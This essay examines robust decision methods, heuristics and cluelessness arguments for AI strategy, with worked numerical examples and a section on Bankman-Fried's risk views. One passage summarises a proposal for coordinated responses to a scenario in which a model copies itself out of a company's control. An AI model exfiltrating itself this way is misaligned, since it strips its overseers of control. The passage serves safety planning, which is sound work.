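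In the fifth step, an RDM analyst would try to repair A, which does badly only when progress is fast. Suppose a law that lets the government tighten the rules within weeks lowers A's payoff by 10 units if progress is slow, doesn't change it if progress is medium, and raises it from −60 to 30 if progress is fast. The revised policy scores 90, 20 and 30. Its largest regret is 40, which is lower than B's, and it scores at least 15 in every future. The case for choosing it depends on whether the government would really act within weeks, which the analyst should test next.

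An analyst could also compare the three original policies with *info-gap analysis*, Ben-Haim's method of choosing the option that can tolerate the largest errors and still be good enough. Suppose the best guess is 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, but some of the probability assigned to slow progress may belong to fast progress. Each percentage point moved from slow to fast lowers A's expected value by 1.6 and B's by 0.4. If the government needs an expected value of at least 40, A remains acceptable until 17.5 points have moved and B until 35 have, so B is the most robust choice. C falls short even at the best guess. If the government needs at least 60, only A qualifies.

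Info-gap analysis therefore still depends on the estimate the analyst starts from. If she had started from the colleague's probabilities, A would have been unacceptable at once. The method suits an engineer whose estimate of a load is probably roughly right, but it is less useful when people can't agree on a best guess.

### Hidden probabilities

RDM's supporters avoid assigning a single set of probabilities because they think nobody can justify one. Mogensen and Thorstad, who are broadly sympathetic to the method, ask whether it uses such probabilities anyway. Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of the simulated futures. To treat this as a point in its favor, an analyst has to decide how much weight each future deserves, and if she just counts them, she treats them as equally likely. Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta acknowledged in 1972 that their own measure of robustness in planning gives the same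 ranking as expected value when all outcomes are equally likely and each is worth 1 if acceptable and 0 if not.

The choice of futures can affect the result. If the Colorado analysts had added a few thousand more dry futures, every package would probably have failed more often, even though the river was the same.

Counting sets of probabilities instead of futures does not avoid this problem, according to an old objection from the statistician Leonard Savage. An analyst could consider every way of dividing probability among slow, medium and fast progress, and calculate the share of them in which each policy has an acceptable expected value. But weights on probabilities combine into ordinary probabilities, so someone who gives equal weight to a 10% and a 50% chance of fast progress is in effect using 30%.

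Mogensen and Thorstad suggest replying that the objection depends on the assumption that one set of probabilities is correct and we don't know which. Some philosophers hold that when evidence is incomplete, no single set is correct and the right response is an imprecise opinion. On that view, the share of sets that favor a policy measures how widely the policy is supported, not how probable anything is.

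They are not sure this reply will persuade people. RDM's own supporters often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that correct ones exist. The reply also fails when analysts count futures, as they usually do, because only one future will happen.

The objection seems right about counting, but some of RDM's results don't depend on counting. B scores at least 15 in every future in the table, however the futures are weighted. Bloom's 30% figure and the 22% and 42% in the AI example are probabilities at which the decision would change, and people must still judge whether the actual probability is above or below them.

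### Why settle for good enough?

An analyst who wants a robust policy could look for the one that is *best* in the widest range of cases, instead of the one that is good enough in the widest range. The management scientist Martin Starr proposed this in the 1960s. The two approaches can lead to different choices, as they do for the three AI policies. The figures below give equal weight to every possible division of probability among slow, medium and fast progress.

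| Share of divisions on which the policy has | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highest expected value | 19% | 39% | 42% |
| An expected value of at least 15 | 56% | 100% | 99% |
| An expected value of at least 55 | 16% | 6% | 13% |

Starr's approach selects C. Robust satisficing selects B if 15 is good enough.

Mogensen and Thorstad defend the second approach by comparing it to an election in which each set of probabilities is a voter. Under Starr's method, every voter names one favorite. Under robust satisficing, voters approve every candidate they find acceptable. Voting for a single favorite lets similar candidates split the vote. Suppose the government replaces C with two versions of strict controls, each slightly better than the other in half of the cases that C used to win. Each version gets about 21%, and B wins with 39%, though nothing about B has changed. Any policy can be divided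 into any number of versions, so the result would depend on how someone wrote the list of policies. With approval voting, anyone who accepts one version of strict controls will almost always accept the other, so the two versions don't take votes from each other.

This is a good reason to prefer approval to voting for a single favorite, but Mogensen and Thorstad admit that other voting methods might do better than both without needing a threshold. The result also depends heavily on the threshold. In the last row of the table, where good enough means 55, A wins and B comes last. A government could choose its preferred policy and then look for a threshold that supports it. It can guard against this by setting the threshold before anyone runs the model, or by publishing the results for several thresholds.

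### When a new option changes the winner

A related problem is that a policy's regret depends on which other policies are considered. Suppose someone proposes policy D, an emergency program designed entirely for fast progress. It scores −100 if progress is slow, 0 if medium and 150 if fast. D raises the best available result for fast progress from 70 to 150, which increases every other policy's regret in that future by 80.

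| Policy | Largest regret without D | Largest regret with D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 130 | 210 |
| B | 50 | 130 |
| C | 90 | 90 |
| D | | 200 |

Adding D to the list changes the option with the smallest maximum regret from B to C, even though D itself is a poor choice by this standard. An official who favored strict controls could propose D just to get C chosen.

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, by Lempert, Popper and Bankes, gives a practical reason for using regret: people want to avoid choices that will later look foolish compared with the alternatives. If D is a real possibility, a government that chose B and then saw fast progress would find its choice harder to justify.

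Mogensen and Thorstad think it matters more that adding an option doesn't change which policy wins, and they recommend a fixed threshold. After D is added, B is still the only policy that scores at least 15 in every future. They add that regret is a strange way to measure catastrophe. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the Earth uninhabitable and nobody could have prevented it, every policy would have zero regret despite the catastrophe. Every policy would also have zero regret in a future where AI kills everyone whatever governments do.

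A fixed threshold has the opposite weakness. When every policy falls below it, the threshold doesn't distinguish a policy that leads to a thousand deaths from one that leads to a million, but regret does. Analysts can report both, and for AI they probably should, because these differences matter most in the worst futures.

### Are these methods heuristics?

In a separate paper, *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics*, Thorstad argues that RDM, info-gap analysis and planning with a few scenarios are best understood as heuristics for institutions. He wanted to know whether institutions, like individuals, have heuristics that work for many kinds of problem. Most of the rules researchers have found in companies apply to one business. Cisco, for example, would buy only companies with at most 75 employees, at least 75% of them engineers.

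He identifies four features that these methods share with heuristics. They leave out relevant information and reach only some of the conclusions that the rest would support. An info-gap analyst, for example, works out how wrong her guess can be before a policy becomes unacceptable, but not how bad the result would then be. The methods also combine the search for options with the choice between them, and they include advice on building the model as well as on reading its results.

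This interpretation helps him answer two objections. Some critics ask why institutions don't just maximize expected value. He replies that expected value can be the criterion of rightness without being the best decision procedure. Others say info-gap analysis is only maximin, the old rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He replies that the new part is the whole process of framing the problem, finding options and deciding when to stop, not just the final choice.

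RDM only partly fits this report's definition of a heuristic. It ignores information, since it often leaves out probabilities even when people have useful evidence about them, but it is not simple. The Colorado study needed 23,508 futures, a monthly simulation of a river system and the cooperation of seven states. Thorstad himself says that such methods are costly, slow and require expertise many individuals lack. He thinks they are still cheaper than a conventional probabilistic model of similar quality, which most institutions couldn't afford.

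The tests in which take-the-best or equal portfolio shares beat complex models are not evidence for RDM. Those rules did better partly because they require little or no estimation. An RDM analyst avoids estimating a single probability for each future, but she still has to choose a range for every uncertain factor and a model to connect them, and other choices could favor a different policy.

His argument that RDM is a *good* heuristic is also weaker than his argument that it is a heuristic. He points out that institutions have the necessary staff, deliberate in groups, learn their methods and face high stakes, and that RDM was designed for such conditions. But RDM could suit those conditions and still give bad answers. In the paper with Mogensen, he accepted that if RDM is a heuristic whose success depends on circumstances, supporting it requires evidence that it succeeds, and that little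 such evidence exists for long-term policy.

### Interest-rate rules in rival models

Economists have used simulations across rival models to test rules that really are simple. Central banks raise interest rates to reduce inflation and lower them to help a weak economy. In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed a rule that needs only two facts about the economy:

interest rate = 1 + 1.5 × inflation + 0.5 × output gap

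All the figures are percentages, and the output gap is how far the economy's production is above its normal level. If inflation is 4% and production is normal, the rate should be 7%. If inflation falls to 2%, the rate should be 4%.

Levin, Wieland and Williams (1999) tested many rules for setting interest rates in four models of the American economy. Simple rules that adjusted the existing rate in response to inflation and output did about as well as rules with many more inputs. A simple rule that worked well in one model still came close to the best possible result in the other three. Complicated rules typically did badly outside the model they were designed for. This resembles overfitting, except that the rules were fitted to the peculiarities of one theory rather than to noise in a sample.

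In all four models, people anticipated the central bank's future actions. *Robust monetary policy with competing reference models* (Levin and Williams, 2003) used models that differed in how people form expectations and how long inflation persists. A rule designed for one of these models could do very badly in another. Levin and Williams still found simple rules that worked reasonably well in all of them, as long as the central bank cared substantially about keeping both inflation and output stable. They found no such rule for a central bank that cared only about inflation.

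This is better evidence for simple rules than RDM offers, because simplicity was part of what the economists tested. Even so, they used a lot of computation to find rules that a banker could then apply with a pocket calculator. Someone designing a rule for an AI company could also use heavy computation to find a rule that is simple to apply. In all the rival economic models, higher interest rates eventually reduce inflation, so a compromise between the models was possible. But people who study AI strategy disagree about whether faster progress increases or reduces the danger. If slowing down does 10 units of good in one model and 10 units of harm in another, no compromise on the speed of progress will do well in both.

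### Proposals for AI

Several writers have recommended these methods, or something close to them, for AI or for policy in a time of rapid change. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, makes the general case that analysis built on predictions can undermine trust and lead to bad decisions when surprises are certain, and that experts should use several models and work out robust policies with the people affected. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that AI is a complex system whose failures may spread too fast for regulators to wait for full information. They compare early regulation to closing borders in a pandemic, which works best before anyone knows how bad the disease is. They also want rules that governments can change quickly.

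Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, applies RDM most directly to AI companies. He argues that their safety policies concentrate on preventing accidents and say little about how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. One example is a model that copies itself out of a company's control but can't improve itself, so nobody is sure how dangerous it is. He proposes a public registry of such scenarios, in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would record in advance what they would do. Officials could then look for gaps and conflicting plans. Companies might also put up money they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

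In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller draw on the Cold War to argue that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' military uses of AI, without trying either to win a race to artificial general intelligence or to slow it down. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes and to keep future options open. This resembles robust satisficing, but the strategy is robust only to the dangers Frelinger and Mueller have in mind. Someone who thinks the main danger is the speed of progress itself would expect it to fail in the futures that worry her most.

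A 2026 proposal on LessWrong comes closest to an actual simulation. It calls for software that generates tens of thousands of futures, so that think tanks can test their plans. The futures would differ in, for example, whether a blockade of Taiwan leads to the destruction of its chip factories and whether the United States has stockpiled chips. The proposal compares this method to testing a strategy for the board game Othello on billions of games to see when it loses. It also warns that if many think tanks used the same model, they might all overlook the same danger.

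All of these works rely on argument, and none tests an AI policy the way the Colorado study tested water plans. The LessWrong author knew of nobody doing this kind of modeling for AI governance, but expected no major hurdles in applying a proven method to a new field. That seems too optimistic. Othello has fixed rules and a final score, but a model of AI policy would need its own rules for how companies, governments and AI systems respond to one another, and people disagree about those rules.

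An early RDM study of climate policy shows why simulating AI policies this way would be hard. Robalino and Lempert (2000), as Mogensen and Thorstad describe, tested carbon taxes and subsidies for clean technology in 1,611 futures. To keep the futures plausible, they required their model to reproduce about 50 years of economic growth and energy use, and they assumed that new technologies would spread no faster than the fastest had in the past. AI has no comparable record for ruling out bad models. Assuming that AI will spread no faster than past technologies would also exclude many of the futures that people worried about AI most want to examine.

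A simulation of the researcher's decision about the job offer would probably show that declining does well in futures where faster progress is harmful and badly in futures where it is helpful, which she already knew. The method could be more useful for questions whose mechanics people understand better. For example, analysts could estimate how long AI companies could keep training large models if chip shipments from Taiwan stopped, or how many inspectors a government would need to test every new model before release if companies released them twice as often.

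## Does heuristics research carry over to AI strategy?

No published study has compared a simple rule with an explicit calculation on the same AI strategy decisions and scored the results. Using heuristics research to support such a rule therefore means extrapolating from studies of cities, stocks and flu to choices that come up rarely and give almost no feedback. Some philosophers and grantmakers think simple procedures are reasonable even when the most important effects lie far in the future, while others think the case for them fails under those conditions.

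### Getting out of bed and giving away a billion dollars

Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, start from the view that most of an action's expected value usually comes from its effects on the distant future, because so many people may live then. This view creates two problems for ordinary choices. The first is decision paralysis. Someone who gets up early may get more done, and her work may influence a student who later governs a country. Nobody knows whether such effects are good or bad on balance, so it is unclear how a reasonable person should choose. The second is demandingness, because trying to model the distant effects of getting up would take years.

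They reject several solutions. Gathering more evidence takes even more effort. Assuming that the unknown effects cancel out means assuming a striking coincidence, since people can usually think of reasons on both sides. Assigning precise probabilities makes the choice depend on differences that no one can detect, such as whether getting up early has a 10⁻¹⁶ or a 10⁻¹⁴ chance of preventing a catastrophe.

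A person could also use a range of probabilities. The researcher with the job offer put the chance p that the company would keep its promise somewhere between 1% and 30%. The expected value of accepting, 100p − 10, runs from −9 to +20, compared with 0 for declining. Thorstad and Mogensen criticize every rule they consider for choosing between ranges.

| Rule | Verdict on the job | Their objection |
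|---|---|---|
| Any option that is best somewhere in the range is allowed | Accept or decline | It allows almost anything |
| Only an option that is best throughout the range is allowed | Neither | It often leaves nothing allowed |
| Only verdicts that hold throughout the range count | None | It is silent when people need advice |
| Take a weighted average of the worst and best values | Accept if the worst gets less than 69% of the weight | It ignores everything in between |

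Their solution is to ask which way of deciding is reasonable rather than which act is best, and they call this a question of *procedural rationality*. Someone can choose the best act by a bad method. In their example, Frank invests in a company because voices in his head tell him to, and the investment happens to be the best one given his evidence.

They think the reasonable method is often obvious. Someone giving away a billion dollars should gather a lot of evidence and model the long-run effects in detail. Someone giving away $500 should let a larger organization decide, if possible, and otherwise make a rough comparison. Someone deciding when to get up should think only briefly, and only about the short-term effects.

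Thorstad and Mogensen list seven factors that explain these verdicts. The first three in the table concern the effort of deciding, and the other four concern bias and variance. The last column applies each factor to the job offer.

| Factor | Favors a simple procedure when | The job offer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of deciding | It is high | Low compared with years of work |
| Stakes | They are low | High |
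| Predictability of long-term effects | It is low | Low |
| Number of variables | It is large | Large |
| Extra assumptions | They are many and rest on little data | Many, including how speed affects danger |
| Bias in estimated inputs | It is large | Probably large |
| Chance to test the model | There is none | None |

Cost and stakes favor calculation, while the other factors favor a simple procedure. For the billion-dollar decision, Thorstad and Mogensen favor detailed models. They accept that large decisions about the long term should be hard, and say that anyone who found them easy would be "suspected of oversimplifying things". Their argument is mainly about everyday choices, so it gives little direct support to a researcher who wants a quick rule for choosing between careers.

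Their verdict on the billion dollars is also hard to reconcile with their last four factors. A large budget pays for more analysts, but they can't observe the distant future to check whether their detailed model has overfitted. That model may be no more accurate than the $500 donor's rough one.

### Cluster thinking and simple arguments

Karnofsky had already defended a different kind of simplification in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). In *sequence thinking*, a person builds a single model, fills in her best guess for each part, and accepts the resulting conclusion. In *cluster thinking*, she considers the decision from several perspectives, works out what she should do according to each, and limits the influence of those she trusts least.

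Karnofsky's example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that researches space colonization. A sequence thinker halves the vaccine estimate twice, for optimism and incompetence, leaving a quarter. She cuts the space estimate by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95%, leaving 1/8,000. Space research still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the vaccine estimate. If its goal seems 200 billion times as important, a figure he uses elsewhere in the essay, the cuts don't change the result. A cluster thinker counts the space estimate as one weak point in favor of that charity, however large the number is.

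He also worries about missing steps. The economist Robin Hanson argued for having one's body frozen after death from ten propositions, each of which he thought 50% to 80% likely. At 65% each, the chance that all ten are true is about 1.3%. If one of them really has a chance of 1 in 100,000, the combined chance falls to about 2 in 10 million. The estimate can be just as far off if the list leaves out a necessary condition.

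In the job offer example, the researcher's calculation would be one perspective. Others might be the opinion of colleagues she respects and the record of people who joined organizations to change them. If the calculation is the least reliable of these, raising the possible benefit from 100 units to 10,000 would not give it more influence. This protection is useful in a field where people can justify almost anything by multiplying a small probability by the harm of human extinction.

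But cluster thinking is not a firm rule, since the researcher weighs the perspectives again each time. It is closer to tallying, with a limit on how much any one cue can count. Karnofsky points out that successful forecasting systems also combine several models, but people can score those systems against results, while the researcher has to judge for herself which perspectives are reliable. He also suggests demanding stronger arguments for stranger conclusions. Someone who applied that strictly would probably have dismissed the danger from AI when few people took it seriously.

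Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that simple arguments hold up better than complicated ones when people's picture of the future is badly wrong. A long argument fails if any of its steps is false. The argument that economic progress or better information is generally good has few steps, so it is less likely to fail.

His example shows how hard this is to apply to AI. A preference for simple arguments doesn't help her decide whether to take the job in training efficiency, because there are equally simple arguments for taking it and for declining it. The first is that technological progress usually makes people better off, and the second is that she shouldn't speed up something dangerous that nobody can control.

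### DiGiovanni's objection

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, thinks none of this works for people who care impartially about everyone their actions affect, however distant. He developed the argument in a series of posts about *unawareness*, which means not having thought of some possibilities at all, or having only a very coarse idea of them. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, reduces it to three premises:

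1. To prefer one act to another on impartial grounds, a person needs reason to expect that an idealized version of herself, able to add up all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value.
2. If her understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, she has no such reason in either direction.
3. Everyone's understanding of the total consequences is that coarse.

Impartial concern for outcomes therefore never justifies choosing one act over another. For example, "AI takes over" covers many futures that differ enormously in value, and nobody can list them or say how likely each one is.

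DiGiovanni doesn't mean that the options are equally good. If accepting and declining were tied, a signing bonus worth 1 unit would make accepting better. But when the value of accepting runs from −9 to +20, the bonus only moves the range to −8 to +21, and the researcher still can't say whether accepting is better than declining. He thinks a faint intuition in favor of one option fails to settle the choice for the same reason.

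A rule's past success is useful evidence if the new problem resembles the old ones. A person can eat a sandwich without worrying about unknown dangers because she has eaten many and understands how sandwiches affect people. An altruist in 1800 might reasonably have promoted peace and careful reflection, and both probably did people good over the next two centuries. But DiGiovanni argues that familiar social and economic forces still shaped most human lives over that period. He sees no reason to expect the same strategies to work when the outcome depends on superintelligent machines or the settlement of other planets, so he considers their past success weak evidence.

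His reply to Christiano depends on an argument that he reconstructs roughly as follows:

1. A strategy's value is the sum of all its effects, each weighted by its probability.
2. An effect becomes less probable with every step in the argument for it.
3. The probabilities fall so quickly that one-step effects make up nearly all of the sum.
4. People can find most of the one-step effects with a modest amount of thought.
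5. Strategies with simple arguments behind them will therefore tend to do better.

DiGiovanni accepts that longer arguments are less likely to be right, but he rejects the third premise because complex effects may far outnumber simple ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strategy has two one-step effects, each of which leads to two more, and that each step is 80% reliable.

| Steps | Number of effects | Probability of each | Sum of probabilities |
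|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 64% | 2.6 |
| 3 | 8 | 51% | 4.1 |

If all the effects are equally large, the three-step effects together matter more than the one-step effects, even though each is less likely. The total expected impact falls with each step only if an effect leads to fewer than 1.25 others on average.

The complex effects would not weaken the argument if the good ones offset the bad ones, but DiGiovanni denies that anyone can assume this. Suppose the researcher learns that efficient training methods also make it easier for small groups to build dangerous models. She has no reason to think that an undiscovered benefit exactly balances this harm.

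He seems right that simplicity alone doesn't make complex effects negligible. But they may not usually dominate, because effects can also fade. If another company would have found the same training method three months later, much of the researcher's effect might disappear within a year.

In *Why expect "heuristics" to be robust to unknown unknowns?*, DiGiovanni also answers Thorstad and Mogensen directly. He calls their appeal to bias and variance irrelevant when the problem is a wrong model. This is too strong as a statistical claim, since a wrong model can predict better than the correct one when data are scarce. But his objection succeeds in practice, because we can find out whether a wrong model predicts better only by comparing predictions with results, and nobody has results for a rule of always declining.

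### Replies from a competition

In August 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum ran a competition for critiques of this argument and received 76 essays. Elliott Thornley won first prize (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*). He argued that people can rule out options that are not best at any probability in the range, even when they can't rank the rest. Suppose the researcher could also advise the company part-time.

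| Option | Value if p = 1% | Value if p = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | −9 | +20 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin between accepting and declining | −4.5 | +10 |
| Advise part-time | −5 | +8 |

Advising is better than accepting at 1% and better than declining at 30%, so neither beats it across the whole range. But tossing a coin does, which gives the researcher an impartial reason not to advise. If Thornley is right, the conclusion that such a preference is never justified is false.

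His method still allows her to accept or decline, because each option is best for some values of p. One of the judges, quoted in *Results*, gave little weight to whether an option is best somewhere in the range. For example, continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI lab might be best on one set of probabilities and terrible on another set that favors leaving and campaigning for a pause.

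Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, proposed degrees of preference instead of a yes or no. One of his formulas compares the midpoints of two ranges:

degree of preference = (midpoint of A − midpoint of B) / (half-width of A + half-width of B)

A score of 1 means that the two ranges just touch. For accepting over declining, the score is 5.5/14.5, or about 0.38, which indicates a mild preference for accepting. If a more pessimistic view of the harm lowers the bottom of the range from −9 to −20, the score drops to zero. DiGiovanni replies that such degrees can be as hopelessly vague as the ranges that produce them. The formula also has the same weakness as the weighted average in the earlier table, because it uses only the two extreme values.

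The other second-prize essay, published under the name Impartial Partially, proposes that people base decisions on how they affect particular individuals and set aside those whose fate they can't assess. This approach might favor a program that saves children from malaria now. One judge doubted that it would settle many choices, because the same donation is also good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

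*The learning trap*, another entry, uses a simulation to compare an agent that acts on precise best guesses with agents that use ranges, one of which keeps to the status quo when it can't rank its options. The simulation can show which agent does better in a world whose payoffs the programmer has specified, but not whether the distant future resembles that world, which is the point in dispute.

The judges said that the essays had not significantly changed their minds. This is weak evidence against the essays, because DiGiovanni was one of the judges, and so was Mogensen, who had coauthored *Heuristics for clueless agents*.

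### Does calculation survive any better?

The objection applies to calculation at least as strongly as to heuristics. If the effects that matter most are ones the researcher has never thought of, her table omits them, and a better estimate of p won't fix that. DiGiovanni rejects precise expected values and intuitive best guesses as well as simple rules, so his argument is no reason for her to calculate instead of following her rule.

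Whether the argument undermines a rule depends on why someone keeps it. One commenter on *Cluelessness* objected that it undermines other ways of making decisions as well as consequentialism. That seems true of two-level consequentialism, which values rules for their results and so needs some idea of what those results are. But the argument doesn't seem to affect someone who refuses to lie because a lie wrongs the listener, since she can tell who the listener is without forecasting anything. DiGiovanni recommends falling back on honesty, loyalty and other values that don't depend on impartial calculation, an approach he develops in *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (2025).

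DiGiovanni also grants that the argument applies only to people who give moral weight to consequences however distant they are, not to those concerned only with the near term. Many people who work on AI mainly want to stop it from killing people who are alive today, so they don't need to estimate the value of civilizations on other planets. But they still need to predict a period in which AI may change the world very quickly, and DiGiovanni thinks the next decade could be as unfamiliar to us as the whole twentieth century would have been to someone in 1900. The dispute about whether faster progress makes catastrophe more likely shows that the problem can arise on this shorter timescale too.

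Even if DiGiovanni is wrong, the laboratory results may not apply to AI strategy, because the two settings differ in several other ways.

### Excluding an action leaves a choice to make

The rule against speeding up frontier models only removes some jobs from the list, so take-the-best's success at picking answers is no evidence for it. To defend the rule, the researcher needs to know that the excluded jobs usually do harm and that she has good alternatives, but she doesn't need to know which remaining job is best. If the best excluded job is worth 10 units and the best permitted one is worth 9, she loses only 1 unit by following the rule. If no other job would give her anything like the same influence, she could lose nearly all 10.

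Her rule does require her to pick an answer when she decides whether a job counts as speeding up frontier models. Researchers could test this part by giving the same 50 job descriptions to several people who hold the rule and measuring how often they agree. Close agreement would show that people can apply the rule consistently, but not that following it does any good.

Because of this difference, defenders of firm rules have to argue from the usual effects of the actions the rules exclude and the quality of the alternatives, rather than from the evidence of prediction contests.

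### A few mistakes may matter more than all the others

Most of the laboratory tests treated all wrong answers alike. On new cases, take-the-best was wrong 29% of the time and regression 32%. If each mistake means a loss of 1 unit, take-the-best loses 3 fewer units than regression over 100 decisions, but if one of its mistakes means a loss of 100 units instead, it loses 96 more.

Small experiments also can't detect rare disasters. To be 95% confident that a method causes a disaster less than once in 1,000 uses, someone would need to observe about 3,000 uses without a disaster. There will never be that many comparable decisions in AI strategy.

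The possibility of disaster strengthens the case for a firm rule when breaking the rule is more likely to cause disaster than keeping it. A rule against releasing models before testing them for dangerous abilities meets this condition, because delay would rarely be catastrophic and an untested release might be. The case for the researcher's rule is less clear. Accepting could contribute to a disaster if her work speeds up a dangerous system, but declining could too if the company gives her role in release decisions to someone who approves everything. People who cite rare disasters to support a rule therefore have to show that keeping it doesn't also risk disaster.

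### Nobody has tried most of the field's rules

The heuristics in the prediction studies used past data or had already been tested in many trials. People in AI strategy often adopt a rule because they find an argument for it convincing.

An untested rule isn't safe just because it is simple. In the flu study, repeating last week's figure easily beat Google's model, but repeating last year's figure, which is just as simple, did much worse than the model. It took years of records to show how much the two rules differed in accuracy.

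AI strategy may already have its own example of a simple rule with an important downside that its supporters didn't see. Warning the public about extremely capable AI whenever possible once seemed clearly useful to people worried about it. DiGiovanni notes that the warnings may also have helped bring about the companies now trying to build it.

This difference weakens the case for the field's newer rules, including the one about jobs, far more than it weakens the case for the older rules against lying and breaking promises. It also doesn't favor calculation, since nobody has tested the field's calculations either.

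### Rivals and regulators react

Companies and governments change their behavior when they learn how someone makes decisions, whereas a city's population doesn't change because a psychologist has found a good way to guess it. *Todd and Gigerenzer precis of simple heuristics that make us smart* (Stearns and Dreher, 2016) describes an early exchange about this. The critic Allen argued that social environments demand very complex reasoning because they respond to people. Todd and Gigerenzer answered that simple rules of social exchange can coordinate people without such reasoning.

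Like Parfit's stranded driver, a company can gain from being known to keep its word. Suppose a regulator would give an AI company lighter inspections, worth 5 units a year, if it will report dangerous test results. Such a result appears in one year out of ten, and reporting it costs the company 8 units. A company that calculates case by case, and can hide the result, saves 8 units by keeping quiet. A regulator who expects this will not offer lighter inspections. Over ten years, a company trusted to follow the reporting rule gains 50 − 8 = 42 units, and a company known to calculate gains nothing.

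Thorstad and Mogensen use a more extreme case, which Parfit took from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. If the man could make himself temporarily insane, he would no longer respond to the threat, so it would be useless. They use the case to show that it can be reasonable to adopt an unreasonable way of deciding. The man's plan works only if the robber can see that he has lost his reason. Likewise, a company gains nothing from a commitment that outsiders don't know about or don't believe.

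People can also defeat a rule by adapting to it. A company that wants to hire people with scruples about speeding up AI can rename its training efficiency team "safety infrastructure", much as banks learned to hold assets that made their risk-weighted ratios look good. A candidate who relies on the job title won't notice what the team does, though one who judges each job by its likely effects might. Todd and Gigerenzer's answer applies better to people who deal with each other repeatedly and want to cooperate than to an opponent looking for loopholes.

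Other people's reactions therefore strengthen the case for rules that are public, easy to check and hard to evade, and weaken the case for narrowly worded rules that others have a reason to get around.

### Choosing the rule may take a calculation

Scarce data and low predictability favor simple rules but don't determine which rule to use. Researchers in the prediction studies could test several rules to find out. If the researcher chooses between "never speed up frontier models" and "go wherever you will have the most influence" by estimating the results of each, she has to answer the same questions about speed and influence that she hoped to avoid by using a rule.

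Thorstad and Mogensen would deny that she needs such an estimate. They argue that a way of deciding can be reasonable even if nobody has shown that adopting it maximizes expected value, and they rely on fairly clear intuitions about cases like the billion dollars and the alarm clock. DiGiovanni thinks intuitions about what works over the long term are extremely unreliable. The intuition about the alarm clock seems safe because people agree on it. People who know AI well disagree about whether anyone should take the researcher's job, so she can't rely on intuition in the same way.

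Calculating once, when she chooses the rule, still has advantages over calculating for every offer. She can do it before a company has flattered her or named a salary, and colleagues can check her reasoning. She can also average over many jobs, which removes some errors. Suppose her estimate of any one job's value contains an error that all such jobs share, with a standard deviation of 2, and an independent error particular to that job, with a standard deviation of 3. The typical error is then

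for one job: √(2² + 3²) ≈ 3.6

for the average of 25 jobs: √(2² + 3²/25) ≈ 2.1

Averaging across jobs nearly eliminates mistakes about particular managers and promises. But the typical error never falls below 2, however many jobs she includes, because a mistake about whether faster progress is harmful affects every job in the same way.

Choosing a firm rule still requires difficult estimates, but people can make them at a better time and with less noise. That is a strong reason to have a rule when most mistakes come from temptation or from the details of the case, as they do with lying. It is a weaker reason for the rule about jobs, where the largest uncertainty is common to all cases. If a hundred researchers adopt that rule and are wrong about the effects of speed, all hundred will turn down jobs that would have done good.

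## Personal rules among people working on AI risk

In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and gave heavily to projects meant to help the distant future. Cowen asked whether someone who wants to maximize total welfare should be neutral about risk, and Bankman-Fried said he felt very strongly that they should. Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything, and asked whether Bankman-Fried would keep playing it, double or nothing.

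In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (Conversations with Tyler, 2022), Bankman-Fried raised some caveats, such as how anyone could know the odds, and then accepted the hypothetical. When Cowen objected that repeated play would probably leave nothing, Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence". He never quite said that he would keep playing, but he defended doing so and named no point at which he would stop.

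Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02.

| Rounds | Chance that anything is left | Earths if so | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1 in 840 | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 1 in 700,000 | 1,048,576 | 1.49 |

Someone who correctly redoes the arithmetic after every win in Cowen's game never finds a reason to stop, so she plays until she loses everything. Shrinking her estimates or getting a second opinion wouldn't help, because Cowen supplied the probabilities. The decision depends on how much an extra Earth is worth, and anyone who values a second Earth at less than about 96% of the first should refuse even one round. Following a firm rule against staking everything also means refusing, without having to settle what Earths are worth.

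Bankman-Fried followed a firm rule against eating meat. He told Cowen that he had spent six months trying to become vegetarian by deciding at each meal. He would stand in the cafeteria, think for four minutes, and get a steak and cheese sandwich. Then a friend asked whether he was vegetarian, he said yes, and he stopped eating meat altogether. He didn't object in principle to meat from animals that had lived good lives, but he didn't want to spend 30 minutes at dinner working out how a particular animal had lived.

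### What FTX's collapse adds

FTX collapsed in November 2022. Bankman-Fried received a 25-year prison sentence for defrauding its customers (Confino 2024, *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking*). The interview can seem to explain the crime, and Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, reprinted the exchange under the title *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024). Bankman-Fried had also told the Dwarkesh Podcast that people trying to help the world would be overrepresented among the most "and maybe least successful" people.

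But a fraud is poor evidence about expected-value reasoning in general. Many people have committed fraud out of greed or to hide losses, without any theory of expected value. His answer about imaginary Earths doesn't show how he decided what to do with his customers' money. Even if he did calculate, both sides of the dispute can explain the case. A defender of calculation can say that he calculated badly, since a careful calculation would have included the customers' losses and the damage to the causes he funded. A defender of firm rules can reply that a rule against fraud would have worked even if he calculated badly.

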